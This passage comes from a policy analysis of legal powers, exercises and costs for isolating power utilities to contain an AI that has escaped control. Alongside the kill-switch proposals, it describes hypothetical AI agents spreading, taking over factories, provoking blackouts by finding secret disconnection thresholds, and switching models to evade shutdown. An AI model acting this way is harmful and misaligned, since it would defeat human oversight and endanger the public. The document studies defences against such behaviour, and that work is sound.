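Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers a new power to order regulated organisations to act. According to the UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, last updated in March 2026, the power would cover energy, drinking water, transport, health, digital infrastructure, data centres and larger IT service companies. The government gave the example of Chinese state hackers who had placed themselves inside American water, energy and transport networks. If the same happened in Britain, ministers could not order the affected companies to act under current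 law.

The secretary of state would first have to decide that a "security or operational compromise", or the threat of one, puts national security at risk. The direction would also have to be necessary and proportionate. Ministers would consult the company beforehand unless doing so would harm national security. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of £17 million or 10 percent of its turnover, whichever is higher, and up to £100,000 for each day it continued to disobey.

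The policy paper's worked example is a direction to look for a hidden intruder and, if necessary, remove it. The example doesn't include disconnecting a company, although a direction could require a company to take or refrain from any specified action. The UK government's companion paper, *Power to direct regulators*, describes a similar power over each sector's regulators.

The bill had reached report stage in the House of Lords, near the end of its passage, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. In late October 2026, peers were still due to debate a new government clause on AI. Even after the bill becomes law, the power of direction will need secondary legislation to take effect.

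In the meantime, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption of energy supplies. Ministers have to show that existing law is insufficient or too slow, but the regulations can then do almost anything an act of Parliament can. They expire after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them. The Act is broad enough to cover a disconnection, but somebody would have to draft the regulations while the AI was still active.

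### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Appeal | Liability protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC standards | Threat to reliability | Grid operator or reliability coordinator | As long as needed | Review afterwards | None in the standards |
| Federal Power Act, 202(c) | War, shortage or other emergency | Energy secretary | Up to 90 days if the order conflicts with environmental law, renewable | Rehearing, then the courts | For breaches of environmental law |
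| Federal Power Act, 215A | Electronic or physical attack, pulse or solar storm | President, then energy secretary | 15 days, renewable | Reconsideration by the department | For breaches of grid rules, except in gross negligence |
| Communications Act, 706 | National emergency for radio; war or its threat for wires | President | For wires, until six months after the threat ends | Lawsuit over the amount of compensation | Government pays compensation |
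| EU 2017/2196 | Grid in an emergency state or close to one | System operator | As long as needed | National law | National law |
| EU 2019/941 | Electricity crisis | National authority | Until the crisis ends | National law | National law |
| Australian infrastructure act | Serious incident that the company cannot or will not handle | Home affairs minister, with two others for direct intervention | Up to 20 days, renewable | Very limited court review | For acts in good faith |
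| UK bill | Compromise that threatens national security | Secretary of state | Set in the direction | Judicial review | None in the policy paper |

The time limits are short compared with the three months of isolation that the Australian Signals Directorate asked operators to plan for in 2025. An American order would have to be reissued about five times to last that long. A company could stay disconnected voluntarily between orders, but might lose its legal protection.

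Liability matters most for the quickest decisions. A utility that breaks a reliability rule while following an energy secretary's order under section 215A is protected. A shift supervisor who opens the same breakers an hour earlier, without an order, does not have that protection.

### Would these powers cover an AI?

None of the powers in the table mentions an AI that has escaped control. Whether they would cover one depends on how each law describes the emergency. NERC's standards, section 202(c) and the two European regulations describe a condition of the grid, regardless of who caused it. They would therefore apply once an AI had caused a shortage or an overload, but they do little before then.

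A law written to address attackers can apply earlier but may not cover an AI at all. Section 215A refers to a "malicious act" using electronic communication. An AI that deliberately sabotages breakers might qualify, although lawyers could dispute whether software can act maliciously. A fault in a vendor's AI that trips the same breakers probably wouldn't qualify. Control-room staff can't quickly tell an accident from an attack, so the president might have to sign a declaration before anyone knew whether the section applied.

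Australia's definition of a cyber incident depends on unauthorised access, modification or interference. This is harder to apply to an AI that a utility has permitted to send switching commands, because the AI has authorised access even when it takes an unauthorised action. Amendments in 2024 reduced the problem by extending the directions to other kinds of incident, but direct intervention by the Signals Directorate still requires a cyber incident.

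The British wording is the most flexible of the three because an "operational compromise" does not require an attacker. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that if an energy company uses an AI model, the new clause could also bring the model's developer within the law as a critical supplier. That would be particularly useful in the vendor-wide case, when the government would otherwise have to direct each utility separately.

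### Attempts to close the gap

Researchers identified this gap before any incident tested it. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues recommended that the US government write plans for specific AI emergencies, decide what would trigger them and hold regular drills. They noted that the country's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. A year later, with such triggers still undefined, Somani and colleagues recommended that AI developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory.

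The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, studied the British government's readiness for an AI disaster such as disruption of critical infrastructure. CLTR concluded that officials lack the emergency powers to respond, TIME reported. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, CLTR recommends letting the government demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. CLTR also wants regular readiness tests that include the leading AI companies.

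Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed amending the cyber bill to create an emergency shutdown power. He wanted to stop a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. TechRound reports that data centre operators would have received notice where possible and could have challenged an order in the High Court. They would also have had to take part in emergency exercises and install monitoring before resuming operations.

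The government rejected the idea in September 2026. Its spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them abroad (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026)). This is a fair objection to a national off switch, but a much weaker one to disconnecting a power company, which works wherever the AI is running.

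A month later the government announced a review of protections for hospitals and utilities. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) adds that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents.

The American AI Kill Switch Act directly addresses loss of control. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario, without requiring malice, as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down its system after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

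Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes other limits of the bill. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Incidents during structured tests don't count, so the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began during one. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. In late November 2026 the bill was still in a House committee.

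A separate Senate bill would have left companies in control of the kill switch, according to NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'*, and an attempt to fast-track the bill failed in September.

These proposals mostly act on the AI's developer, but containment also requires the utility to cut its own links. An order to the developer could help if the AI were cloud-hosted and the developer still controlled the model, but even then it might fail. The law professor Thinh Nguyen points out in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that an AI agent consists of a model and a small program that directs it. If one company's model stops responding, the program can switch to another's.

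### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how senior officials might make such decisions. Smith and colleagues ran the same two-hour exercise, Robot Insurgency, with four groups over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants included former deputy secretaries, serving officials from several departments and outside analysts. They played members of a National Security Council committee advising the president.

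In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have found that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

All four groups wanted to know who was behind the attack because the response depended on it. Participants saw an attack by China as an act of war that required a military response, but if an AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks. Some measures made sense either way, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

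Participants could not decide which systems to shut down. They didn't know which were most vulnerable, or whether a large shutdown was possible. When choosing which infrastructure to disconnect, they fell back on the government's standard list of critical sectors, which was too general for the purpose. They also had no estimate of the harm their measures would do. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some wanted citizens to help destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that citizens would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

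One group noticed that the AI might have compromised the telephones and networks needed to send any order. Some participants wanted physical shutdown switches built into the equipment, for much the same reason that a utility needs breakers it can open by hand.

The exercise is weak evidence of how quickly officials would order a disconnection. RAND chose the one-week gap between the turns, and 33 of the 50 participants were analysts. Only one of the third group's twelve members was a current or former official. Participants had no time to prepare, although real officials might not have much either. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack. A government that has no list of isolation points can't order a precise disconnection, however quickly its officials meet. The utilities could supply that list, since mapping every connection is already part of the Australian guidance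 to them.

### Cuts authorised in advance

A government or utility could avoid these delays by authorising disconnection in advance. The simplest version lets the shift supervisor act when written conditions are met. A more drastic version lets equipment cut the link automatically.

Speed is the main argument for automatic disconnection, since an AI already on the control servers might need only seconds to cause damage. Power engineers accepted this reasoning long ago for load shedding. They agree the thresholds in advance, and when the frequency falls to 49 hertz, shedding starts automatically, without a minister's approval. The European code requires operators to include such measures in their defence plans, so an automatic response to a failing control system would have a legal model.

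Written authority given in advance also removes some of the pressure on the person on duty, because it makes an early disconnection easier to defend. Without it, a supervisor who cuts off a healthy grid may lose their job, while one who waits an hour for certainty can say they followed normal procedure.

False alarms are the most serious drawback of automatic disconnection. Grid frequency is easy to measure, but no comparable measurement exists for loss of control of an AI. Suppose 20 utilities each install a detector that raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Together they would disconnect by mistake about seven times a year. If a real emergency occurred at one of them every ten years and the detectors caught 90 percent of cases, there would be roughly 80 mistaken disconnections for every correct one, and staff would soon look for a way to switch the detectors off.

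Requiring two independent detectors to agree would reduce false cuts to about one in 137 years while catching 81 percent of real emergencies. Real detectors would not be fully independent, since a software update or maintenance work could set off both. By these figures, adding a second detector would still help more than slightly improving the first.

An AI could also provoke a disconnection. If it knew that unexpected commands to ten breakers would island the grid, it could send them when imports were heaviest, and the utility's own protection would then cause a blackout. Keeping the thresholds secret helps only until the AI finds the document or settings that contain them. Even a disconnection ordered in good faith can do harm if officials set the threshold too low. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned ITPro that AI shutdowns could similarly cause disruption if companies or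 governments trigger them too aggressively or without clear standards.

Both objections are much stronger for power lines than for data links. A false islanding can black out a region within seconds, while an AI that provokes a data cut loses its own connections. It therefore makes sense to let equipment cut the data links automatically when two separate signals agree, and to leave the tie lines to a supervisor with written authority to open them. In the operator-hosted case, the automatic cut should also separate the control servers from the substations. This works only if the relays and local controls can run the plant safely until crews arrive.

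The supervisor would still have to decide about the tie lines within minutes, but the AI would already have lost its outside connections. Phoning the neighbouring operators would then take less time than it could save, because they might have to replace hundreds of megawatts as soon as the breakers opened.

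## What running isolated costs

Once a supervisor has opened the tie lines, the utility has to run alone until specialists have removed the AI, and the sixth premise is that it can bear the cost for that long. Four different costs are involved:

- Building the ability to isolate is mostly a one-off expense, for things like separate fibre, switches and synchronous condensers.
- Keeping that ability ready costs money every year, even if the utility never disconnects.
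- Running isolated adds a cost for each day the connections stay open.
- Customers suffer harm if the isolated part runs short of power or collapses.

The first three costs come from isolation itself, while the fourth arises mainly when isolation fails and can be far larger than the others.

### Building it and keeping it ready

The Baltic states' move from the Russian-run grid to the European one has the best-documented construction costs. AST, the Latvian grid operator, puts total investment in the three countries and Poland at almost €2 billion. The EU paid up to 75 percent of the cost of the main projects. CINEA, the EU agency that handles the grants, says they have totaled more than €1.2 billion since 2014.

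That total overstates the cost of being able to run alone, because much of the money went into joining another grid, including lines in Poland and a planned second link between Poland and Lithuania. The synchronous condensers are a better guide to that cost. Latvia received a €55.5 million grant for two condenser stations. If the grant covered 75 percent of the cost, each station cost about €37 million, and the nine that the Baltic operators planned would cost roughly €330 million.

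No comparable figure exists for separating control networks. Heidi Hutchison of the Australian Signals Directorate said in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* that operators would have to pay to assess their needs and perhaps to redesign their systems. The agency timed its advice so that operators could include the work in multi-year investment plans. Replacing a switch that is already due for replacement costs much less than ripping out a new one.

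Estonia's grid operator, Elering, has an agreement with the state energy company to keep 1,036 megawatts of generating capacity available in case the country has to run alone. Consumers pay for this through a fee of €7.58 per megawatt-hour in 2026, according to ERR News' *Kiisa reserve power plant's yearly maintenance cost almost €2 million*. At Estonia's 2025 consumption of 7.9 terawatt-hours, the fee would raise about €60 million a year, or €58,000 per megawatt kept available.

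Elering's own emergency plants at Kiisa are much cheaper to keep, at €1.8 million a year for 250 megawatts, or about €7,200 per megawatt. That figure covers only fixed running costs, and the Kiisa plants burn gas, whereas most of the state company's are old units that burn oil shale.

Standby plants also cost less when they can earn money while on standby. ERR News' *Effect of transmission system fee cuts on average power bill* reports that the Estonian fee will fall by 42 percent in January 2027 because higher electricity prices have let the oil-shale plants sell more power. For a household using 250 kilowatt-hours a month, the fee will drop from about €2.35 to €1.35.

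### Why an island is dearer to run

A connected utility can buy power from the cheapest plant the lines can reach. Suppose a utility needs 1,000 megawatts. It produces 700 at $40 per megawatt-hour and imports 300 at the same price. When it disconnects, it must replace the imports with power from its own gas turbines, which costs $120 per megawatt-hour. The extra cost is 300 × $80, or $24,000 an hour.

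The island also needs its own reserves to cover the loss of its largest plant, say 200 megawatts. The operator might keep that much capacity unused at the plants that cost $40 a megawatt-hour and run more gas turbines instead, which adds $16,000 an hour. The two costs together come to $960,000 a day. Batteries could provide some of the reserve more cheaply.

South Australia ran as an island for 18 days in early 2020. AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q1 2020* (2020) adds up what the market paid to keep the eastern Australian grid stable during that separation and two others that quarter, which lasted seven or eight hours each.

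| Category | Cost of the three separations (A$ million) |
|---|---|
| Frequency reserves | 175 |
| Emergency supply and paid cuts in demand | 27 |
| Compensation for plants ordered to keep running | 22 |
| Wind and solar output held back | 6 |
| Total, after rounding | 229 |

Even if the long separation had caused all of these costs, it would have cost no more than about A$13 million a day. The Australian Energy Council (2020) explains that reserves made up most of the bill because South Australia could no longer use the cheapest offers from other states. The price of one type of fast reserve stayed at the legal maximum of A$14,700 per megawatt-hour for just over six hours, and the total soon triggered a rule that limits prices.

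High reserve prices also made the island harder to run. Generators share the cost of some reserves in proportion to their output, so a wind farm can lose money by generating. On 12 February, 11 of the 14 South Australian wind farms then operating cut their output to avoid the charge, and AEMO had not forecast the sudden drop. An operator planning for a long isolation should suspend such market rules in advance.

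The price of energy itself stayed low. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale Markets Quarterly Q1 2020* (2020) found that more than 40 percent of the state's below-zero prices that quarter occurred during the separations, when the weather was fairly cool and windy. The state had been exporting 550 megawatts to Victoria just before the storm, so the island began with a surplus. Victoria lost that supply during a heatwave, and emergency reserves there and in New South Wales cost A$18.5 million that day. A utility that disconnects can therefore shift some of the cost to its neighbours.

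The A$229 million also overstates what society lost. Much of it was a payment from some companies to others, including gas plants that would have been running anyway. Society's loss was the extra fuel, wear and wasted wind power, which AEMO does not separate out.

### Paying for reserves after the Baltic separation

The Baltic states have had to buy their own reserves since they left the Russian-run grid. Balancing capacity cost them €260 million in eight months of 2025, according to BB.LV's *After synchronizing with Europe, network balancing has already cost Latvia 64 million* (2025). They were connected to continental Europe for nearly all of that time, so the figure reflects the cost of providing reserves locally, not of running as an island.

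A weaker connection quickly raised Estonia's reserve costs in 2025. Elering paid €74 million for reserves from February to December, including €21 million in April but less than €1 million in December (Elering 2026). In April, maintenance reduced the capacity of the lines to Latvia, so Estonia had to buy expensive reserves at home, according to ERR's *Sagedusreservide kulu jäi Eleringil mullu kardetust väiksemaks*. Costs fell later in the year as more companies entered the market, and Litgrid's *Baltic balancing capacity market evaluation report* says prices were steadier from October 2025 to June 2026.

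A separate study published by Elering modelled what would happen if each Baltic country had to buy all its reserves at home. Purchases would cost €1.5 billion more, and the countries would still fall far short of what they needed, which suggests that a small islanded grid may be unable to buy enough reserves at any price. That finding is more useful than the study's estimate of a loss to society of more than €30 billion, which values every missing megawatt at the highest price the market allows.

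Preparing to run alone also restricts ordinary electricity trade. After the separation, operators kept the line between Lithuania and Poland mostly free for emergencies. FREE Policy Briefs' *Energy Security at a Cost* says they expected to allow 150 megawatts of trade on it, down from 500. In May 2026, a large share of the lines between Estonia and Latvia was set aside for reserves. ERR News' *Estonia's frequency market success brings lower prices compared to Latvia, Lithuania* reports that power cost €6 per megawatt-hour in Estonia and €64 in Latvia one Monday.

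Losing imports altogether would cost more. ERR News' *Estonia got half its 2025 electricity from Finland, though prices double* reports that Estonia imported 4.69 terawatt-hours from Finland in 2025. Average prices that year were about €80 per megawatt-hour in Estonia and €40 in Finland, so replacing the imports at the Estonian price would have cost roughly €187 million more, or half a million euros a day. The true figure would be higher, because Estonia would have had to start plants too expensive to run at €80. Keeping the direct-current cables in service would avoid most of this cost, if the operator could trust their controls.

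### Why an isolated control network needs more people

A utility that cuts its data links but keeps its power lines avoids most of those costs but pays for labour instead. Staff have to read instruments, telephone the system operator and carry files between computers. If the control servers are also suspect, staff have to operate the substations themselves.

Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people once holidays and sickness are included. A utility would need 200 technicians to keep two on duty at each of 20 important substations. Employing them for three months at $100,000 a year each would cost $5 million, which is little for a large utility. Finding that many technicians would be much harder than paying them. A company with 30 could staff only three substations this way, so it would have to send roving crews to the rest and accept slower switching.

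Without market data, the operator also has to run plants on a fixed schedule or direct them by telephone. If a turbine that costs $120 per megawatt-hour to run then produces 50 megawatts that a plant costing $40 per megawatt-hour could have supplied, the extra cost is $4,000 an hour.

The Australian Signals Directorate expects operators to compete for fuel, chemicals and specialists in a crisis, and tells them to check that their contracts give them priority. That priority helps only if the supplier has not promised it to every other customer as well.

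Manual operation can reduce output, as it did at the aluminium company Norsk Hydro after a ransomware attack on 19 March 2019. The company disconnected its plants from its network and switched many of them to manual operation. The BBC reported that some long-retired workers came back to help. Hydro's power plants kept running normally on isolated computer systems. The division that makes shaped aluminium products was affected most. A week after the attack, the division's overall production was back to 70 to 80 percent of normal, but its building products unit had almost stopped.

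Hydro estimated the cost at 550 to 650 million Norwegian kroner for the first half of 2019, or roughly $65 million to $75 million. That includes lost production and the effects of damaged computers as well as manual work, so it is an upper limit on the cost of isolation alone. Unlike an aluminium factory, a utility can't reduce output while its staff relearn old procedures, because it has to meet demand every second.

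### What it costs when the lights go out

Economists price an outage using the value of lost load, which is the amount customers would pay to avoid losing one megawatt-hour of electricity. It is usually many times the price of the power, because a shop without electricity loses sales worth far more than its electricity bill. The value varies widely with the customer, the time of day and the length of the outage.

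In the hypothetical Millbrook case, keeping the substation inside the AI's island for two hours, until technicians arrived, left up to 500 megawatt-hours undelivered. At an assumed $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the loss would be up to $5 million. A utility could reasonably accept that loss to stop an AI from disturbing the neighbouring grid. Pricing undelivered energy this way works less well for long outages, in which pipes freeze, food spoils and people die.

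The February 2021 shortage in Texas shows how much larger those losses can be. Direct-current ties can bring only about 1,220 megawatts into the Texas grid, and at the worst point ERCOT had to disconnect 20,000 megawatts of demand. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the state's losses from the storm at $80 billion to $130 billion, and the state health department counted 246 deaths.

The federal inquiry found that grids to the north and east of Texas, which the same storm hit, imported nearly 13,000 megawatts from regions further east. They disconnected far fewer customers than Texas did. If Texas had had ties ten times as large as its existing ones, and its neighbours had had power to spare, it could in principle have covered about 60 percent of its worst shortfall.

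Frozen power plants and gas equipment caused the Texas power shortage, and weak ties to neighboring grids made it worse. The losses therefore can't be attributed to isolation alone, but they do show the danger of islanding a region in extreme weather.

The losses from the Iberian blackout of April 2025 are also a cost of failure. The Spanish employers' association CEOE estimated them at €1.6 billion, and the bank RBC at €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion. Both estimates came within days, before detailed data were available.

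South Australia offers the closest comparison between an island that failed and one that worked. Business SA, a trade association, estimated that the 2016 blackout cost the state's companies A$367 million. Most customers had power again within hours. The later separations cost A$229 million in market payments, but the state kept its power supply. The main one lasted 18 days. The two totals count different things, but the blackout seems to have cost more than the separations, even though it was much shorter.

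### From hours to three months

Nobody has published the cost of isolating a utility for three months, the planning period in Australian guidance. The table is an inference from the shorter cases and from how the systems work.

| Time isolated | Electrical island | Isolated control network |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Highest risk of collapse; reserve prices jump | Staff travel to sites; live data stops |
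| Days | Replacement fuel and lost trade | Overtime; a queue for specialists |
| Weeks | Postponed maintenance; fuel deliveries | Unsent bills; missed patches |
| Three months | A new season, which may no longer suit the island's boundary | Tired staff, failing spares and a large cash shortage |

Multiplying South Australia's cost for 18 days by five would give about A$1.1 billion for three months. This probably overstates the cost of reserves, because prices there peaked in the first days. However, it leaves out maintenance that a grid can postpone for 18 days but not for 90, and it assumes that the island has enough power plants and fuel for a change of season.

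Hutchison told iTnews that a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but that three months would hurt the business. A utility that normally bills $10 million a day would be waiting for $900 million after 90 days. If the meters had kept their readings and customers eventually paid, borrowing the money at 6 percent would cost only about $7 million in interest, but the utility would need a bank willing to lend it $900 million during a crisis. It could arrange that credit beforehand, or keep a simple billing system that works from estimates.

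### When isolation removes an AI the sector needs

All these figures come from utilities that could still run without AI. If a utility depends on an AI in a distant data centre, cutting the data links shuts out the AI but also ends the services it provides. If the AI runs on the utility's own servers, staff can keep using it, but they have to trust the system they are trying to contain.

The loss would quickly affect dispatch. Suppose an AI forecasts the output of 3,000 megawatts of wind power with a typical error of 5 percent, and an older program has a typical error of 9 percent. Going back to the older program would raise the error from 150 to 270 megawatts, so the operator would need about 120 megawatts more reserve. At the $80 difference used earlier, that would add about $230,000 a day. Consumers might also lose the savings that RAND found from automatic control of heating.

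Losing an AI that plans maintenance would do little harm in the first week of isolation. After two months, crews might be inspecting healthy transformers while a faulty one overheated. A short drill would therefore be a poor test of the harm.

Skills are harder to replace than software. Gruetzemacher calls the gradual loss of both skills and control "slow capture". As it happens, the cost of isolation rises while an AI failure becomes more dangerous. A utility can slow this process by running an older forecasting program alongside the AI every day and having staff plan one shift a month from the older program's results. This adds some wages and slightly reduces efficiency, but it also lets the utility check the AI.

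### When cutting is worth the cost

A simple rule compares the cost of cutting with the loss it would probably prevent. Let C be the cost of cutting, L the loss if the AI spreads to other sectors or utilities, and e the share of that loss the cut would prevent. If p is the probability that the AI would spread without the cut, the expected benefit is p × e × L. Cutting is worthwhile when:

p > C / (e × L)

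Suppose, for illustration, that C is $0.5 billion, L is $50 billion and e is 0.5. The threshold is then 0.5 / (0.5 × 50), or 2 percent. With these figures, an operator should cut the connection if the chance of the AI spreading is above 2 percent, even if it probably would not spread.

C has to include the expected cost of a blackout caused by the cut itself. The $0.5 billion might consist of $0.2 billion for running isolated and $0.3 billion for a 10 percent chance of a $3 billion blackout. Reducing that chance to 2 percent through better reserves and practice would lower C to $0.26 billion and the threshold to about 1 percent. If finding the AI took three months and C rose to $5 billion, the threshold would be 20 percent.

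The least certain figure is e, because no utility has yet tried to contain an AI this way.

| Share of the loss the cut prevents (e) | Threshold for cutting |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 percent |
| 0.1 | 10 percent |
| 0.01 | 100 percent, so never |

An operator who thinks e is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 should use the average, 0.5, which leaves the threshold at 2 percent. This works only if e is independent of how likely the AI is to spread, but a more capable AI is probably both more likely to spread and harder to contain.

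Suppose the AI is equally likely to be ordinary or highly capable. An ordinary AI has a 1 percent chance of spreading, and the cut would prevent 90 percent of the loss. A highly capable one has a 9 percent chance, and the cut would prevent only 10 percent. The average chance of spreading is 5 percent, well above the 2 percent threshold, but the expected benefit is $50 billion × (0.5 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.1), or $0.45 billion, which is less than the cost. An operator who averaged the chance of spreading and the share of loss prevented separately would make a cut that isn't worthwhile.

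The rule also favours cutting data links before power lines. If cutting only the data links cost $50 million and prevented 40 percent of the loss, the threshold for doing so would be 0.25 percent. The automatic detectors in the earlier example raised about 80 false alarms for every real emergency, so an alarm had roughly a 1.2 percent chance of being real. Even if every real emergency would have spread, that chance is too low to justify the $0.5 billion cut but high enough to justify disconnecting the data links.

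Gruetzemacher's test is that the damage from an incident should be of roughly the same order as the damage from containing it. Against an AI that copies itself quickly, an operator needs to act on expected damage. The test can be read as advice to wait until the damage is visible, but e would shrink during the wait.

### Would cheap isolation invite needless cuts?

The break-even rule supports Gruetzemacher's argument that leaders are readier to order containment when its harm is manageable, since a lower C justifies acting on weaker evidence. He adds that a credible threat of containment might deter an AI considering a takeover by making the outcome harder to predict. The deterrence claim is more speculative, because it applies only to an AI that plans ahead and believes the threat.

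The objection to making cuts less expensive is that leaders would also cut connections without good reason. If halving the cost of each cut tripled the number of cuts, total spending would rise by half. Gruetzemacher recognises the danger of false alarms for widespread shutdowns, the most extreme case, and considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for them.

People are more likely to order needless disconnections when they don't pay for them. During South Australia's long separation, AEMO's orders to power plants cost A$21.5 million, of which A$17.7 million arose in Victoria. A utility that counted only its own expenses would set its threshold for disconnecting too low. Regulators could make the utility compensate its neighbours for a careless disconnection, but fear of a large bill might make a supervisor hesitate in a real emergency. A fixed charge, known in advance and paid by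 the company, would deter the supervisor less.

The objection matters less for data links. If the plant can run without them, an unnecessary two-hour cut costs some overtime and gives staff practice they need anyway.
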